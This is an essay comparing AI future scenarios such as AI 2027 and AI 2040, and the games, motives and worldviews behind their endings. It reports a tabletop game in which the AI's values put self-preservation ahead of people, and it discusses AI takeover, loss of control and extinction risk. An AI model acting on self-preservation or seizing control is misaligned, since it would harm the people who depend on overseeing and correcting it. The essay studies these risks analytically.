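The race ending also includes some events that the team didn't consider the most likely. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, although it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. The team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events. They wrote what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how involved the government gets, but had to pick something for the details. Lifland recalls assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the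 AIs develop in the story.

AI 2027 kept its date partly because moving the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. When drafting began in early 2024, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought the chance had reached 50%. By publication the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, but they could still defend 2027 as the most likely single year.

Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. "The fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours," his co-authors write. Lifland credits Kokotajlo with the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, so Alexander's rewriting probably affected how the story is told more than how it ends.

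### Endings that come out of games

About 25 tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2027*. In these, people play governments, companies and AIs, and a facilitator works out what happens next. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game the team ran after publishing the scenario. A dozen people took part. One played the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice rolls determined its values, and the result was an AI that would put preserving itself ahead of doing right by people.

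A game like this can show how people might react to a fast takeoff, but not whether takeoff will be fast, because the setup assumes it. There seems to be no published count of how the 25 exercises ended. The closest substitute is Kokotajlo's comment that rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty is common in them, which at least suggests that the team didn't invent Consensus-1's treaty purely to finish the plot.

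Intelligence Rising, a different game, has a fuller record. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of it between September 2020 and July 2024, and draw on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of technology companies racing to build the most advanced AI in the game. Often more than one team builds it on the final turn, a pattern the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Occasionally one side gains a decisive strategic advantage through cyberattacks before anyone has built that AI.

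These games produce several powers much more readily than *AI 2027* does, but the length of a turn may explain much of the difference. A turn in Intelligence Rising represents two years, so two companies three months apart would usually finish on the same turn and count as tied. In *AI 2027*, the front-runner leads everyone else by three months.

The game's safety rule also reflects its designers' assumption, made before anyone played, that one bad AI is enough to ruin everything. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice separately to see whether it is safe, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. If each roll had a 70% chance of success, three teams would all be safe only 34% of the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in contrast, saw extra AIs as extra chances that one would be on humanity's side.

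The players' behavior is more informative. In almost all the games, the facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often cheated. A vote to slow down, like the committee's in *AI 2027*, would have been unusual in these games, although the game's victory conditions also push players towards deployment. The evidence is limited because it rests on the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

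Worldviews and endings can influence each other. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI. It also made them more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

### The same team with a different purpose

After *AI 2027* came out, a reader complained in a question session on Astral Codex Ten that most people who took it seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". The team replied that one of its next projects would be a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and companies. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*. In its AI Futures Project announcement, the team describes the scenario as what should happen, but still "plausible enough to aim for".

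The new purpose changed how the characters behave. American leaders in *AI 2027* act as the team expected them to, while in *AI 2040* they make only good choices. But the story still had to be plausible. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail under "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal works, and the team wrote *AI 2040* to test its own advice this way.

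The intended readers also affected the text. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the team took the auction of galaxies out of the main story because it might put off Washington policymakers. The auction is now in the epilogue and a supplement, so someone who read only the main text would miss much of what the team thinks about who should own the universe.

Kokotajlo's own forecast stayed grim. "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time," he says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He also ranks five dangers there, from least to most worrying: misuse by weak actors, job losses, a third world war, concentration of power and loss of control. The two endings of *AI 2027* show the last two dangers, and *AI 2040* is a plan for avoiding both.

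The assumptions that the two scenarios share are probably the best guide to what the team believes. In both, superintelligence is only a few years away unless governments step in, and Washington and Beijing are the only governments that matter much. Both also assume that a race leaves too little time to be confident about alignment, and that lasting peace depends on AIs that can hold states to a bargain. The number of powers along the way differs between the scenarios, and it reflects each scenario's purpose more than the team's beliefs.

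Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further work, distinguishes predictive scenarios from prescriptive ones. Larsen says that nobody has publicly gamed out a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and links to Amodei's policy essay and *Situational Awareness*, among others. Amodei's "eternal 1991", for example, is an aim with a handful of steps, and it reveals much more about what he hopes for than about what he expects. Larsen also acknowledges that American domestic governance lies further outside the team's expertise, so we shouldn't read firm political convictions into those parts of *AI 2040*.

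### What seven writers need to be true

The table lists the belief each ending depends on most and the danger its writer seems to consider worst. Both columns are interpretations. Buterin hasn't written a full scenario, so his row describes the world he argues for.

| Writer | Belief the ending depends on | Worst danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Technology: an AI can improve faster than rivals can copy it | A bad outcome that nobody can ever correct |
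| Yudkowsky and Soares | Technology: nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals | Human extinction |
| Aschenbrenner | States: America can turn a technical lead into lasting military superiority and use it with restraint | A dictatorship with superintelligence |
| Amodei | Coordination: democracies can stay together and stay democratic | Permanent autocracy, at least among political dangers |
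| Hanson | Markets: useful ideas spread before one firm can exploit them alone | A world government with no rival to replace it |
| Critch | Coordination: competing firms and states fail to agree on limits | Gradual loss of control through competition |
| Buterin | Technology: defense can keep up with attack | One group's lasting dominance |

*Superintelligence* warns of a single AI taking over, but Bostrom has also seen unity as a possible safeguard. Ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, he worried that free competition could gradually eliminate everything people value, and he thought global coordination might be the only remedy. His one-power ending depends on the claim that AI could improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, and he fears being locked into a bad outcome rather than unity itself.

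A statement by MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, is a useful check on what their ending suggests about their worldview. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes MIRI's prediction that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" and its call for an international "off switch". So these two writers, who are as pessimistic about machines as anyone in the table, put their hope in governments working together. Sable's lack of equals is weak evidence of their worldview, since they chose a single AI partly to keep the story simple.

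Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator with a robot army and his trust in American laws and courts both come from *Situational Awareness* itself, so they show that the essay is consistent but aren't an independent check.

What Amodei's ending reveals about him is less clear. In 2024 he already doubted that democracy would win without great effort, so his ending was a hope from the start. His 2026 ranking of threats covers only those who might use AI to seize power, so it doesn't show that he fears autocracy more than an AI that escapes control. By September 2026 he was asking companies to slow down, which is consistent with taking both dangers seriously.

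Economists often assume competitive markets to simplify a problem, and that method would have given Hanson many firms in *The Age of Em* whatever he feared. So the enormous amount of competition in the book doesn't make its world his utopia, even though his later writing is mostly about the dangers of too little competition.

Critch's view needs the least interpretation, because he estimates that extinction through a gradual loss of control is at least three times as likely as a takeover by one power. Buterin dislikes concentrated power whatever the timeline, but his support for Plan A depends on how soon superintelligence is coming.

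The number of powers left at the end of a scenario doesn't show whether its author wants that ending. Bostrom wrote his one-power ending as a warning, as did Yudkowsky and Soares, while Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote theirs as goals.

### Who gets to decide

Oldenburg and Papyshev study "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that science and technology are supposed to bring about. They compare MIRI's statement with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with the harms AI does now. They examine each text for the future it promotes, who wins and loses, what technology is for, and how much choice people have.

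In the three texts, MIRI expects extinction, Andreessen expects abundance through free markets, and DAIR expects existing inequalities to get worse. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, whether that is a global off switch, freedom from regulation or control by the communities affected. They think this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

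I would be wary of calling all of this determinism, however,

 because a warning that disaster will follow unless somebody acts can simply be true. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev's method brings out the shape of a prediction, and checking the prediction takes other evidence. They also read only one text per group, and they leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

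Where a writer places the decisive choice in a scenario shows who they think can still change the outcome, and it is often a better clue to their politics than the number of powers at the end. In *AI 2027* the future depends on a 6–4 vote in a small committee, and in *AI 2040* it depends on an American president's offer to China. Critch's production web has no such moment, because stopping one company just makes room for another. In *The Age of Em*, hardly anyone can choose the outcome.

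### Money and motives

Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AI. Those interests might shape their endings. Amodei's coalition needs companies like his and keeps chips from their Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner predicts trillions of dollars of spending on chips and power, and investors who believed him would bid up shares in the kinds of companies an AI fund is likely to own. Karpf raised a similar suspicion when objecting to Amodei's proposed slowdown.

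The AI Futures Project makes a related charge that is more about self-image than money. It guesses that the heads of the leading AI companies understand the dangers and carry on "perhaps because they think they are the lesser evil". People who see themselves that way may find it easy to believe in endings where responsible insiders win.

The standard reply is that an argument should be judged on its merits. Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence depends on submarines, sensors and missile defenses, not on who is asking. The scenarios also don't all favor AI companies. Amodei lists these companies among the threats and wants the government to be able to block their models. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the leading companies' most important work, which might be bad for their shareholders. A cynic could answer that strict rules help whoever is already ahead, but self-interest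 doesn't explain much if it can explain calls both for and against regulation.

Apparent sacrifices need the same caution. When someone suggested that the *AI 2027* team was motivated by money, a reader on the AI Futures Project blog answered that Kokotajlo had quit OpenAI and risked equity that made up 80% of his family's net worth to speak out about a nondisparagement agreement. Taking that risk is good evidence that he means what he writes, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about how fast takeoff will be.

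An author's interests matter more when readers can't check a claim for themselves. Amodei's statement that AI progress had become drastically faster rested partly on what he could see inside his own company. Because he has a stake in the answer, readers can fairly ask for data, or for an outsider with access to check the claim.

Time and funding can also affect which scenarios get written. *AI 2027* took more than a year and *AI 2040* took most of a year, and few people can work that long without funding. In *daniel kokotaljo*, an interview with *AI 2027*'s lead author, Sun proposed a half-day workshop where people from varied backgrounds could write their own scenarios. Larsen would like to see many competing scenarios, including some for plans he considers worse than Plan A but easier to carry out. Even if every published scenario is well argued, the collection could still be lopsided if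 people with other endings in mind never had time to write them down.
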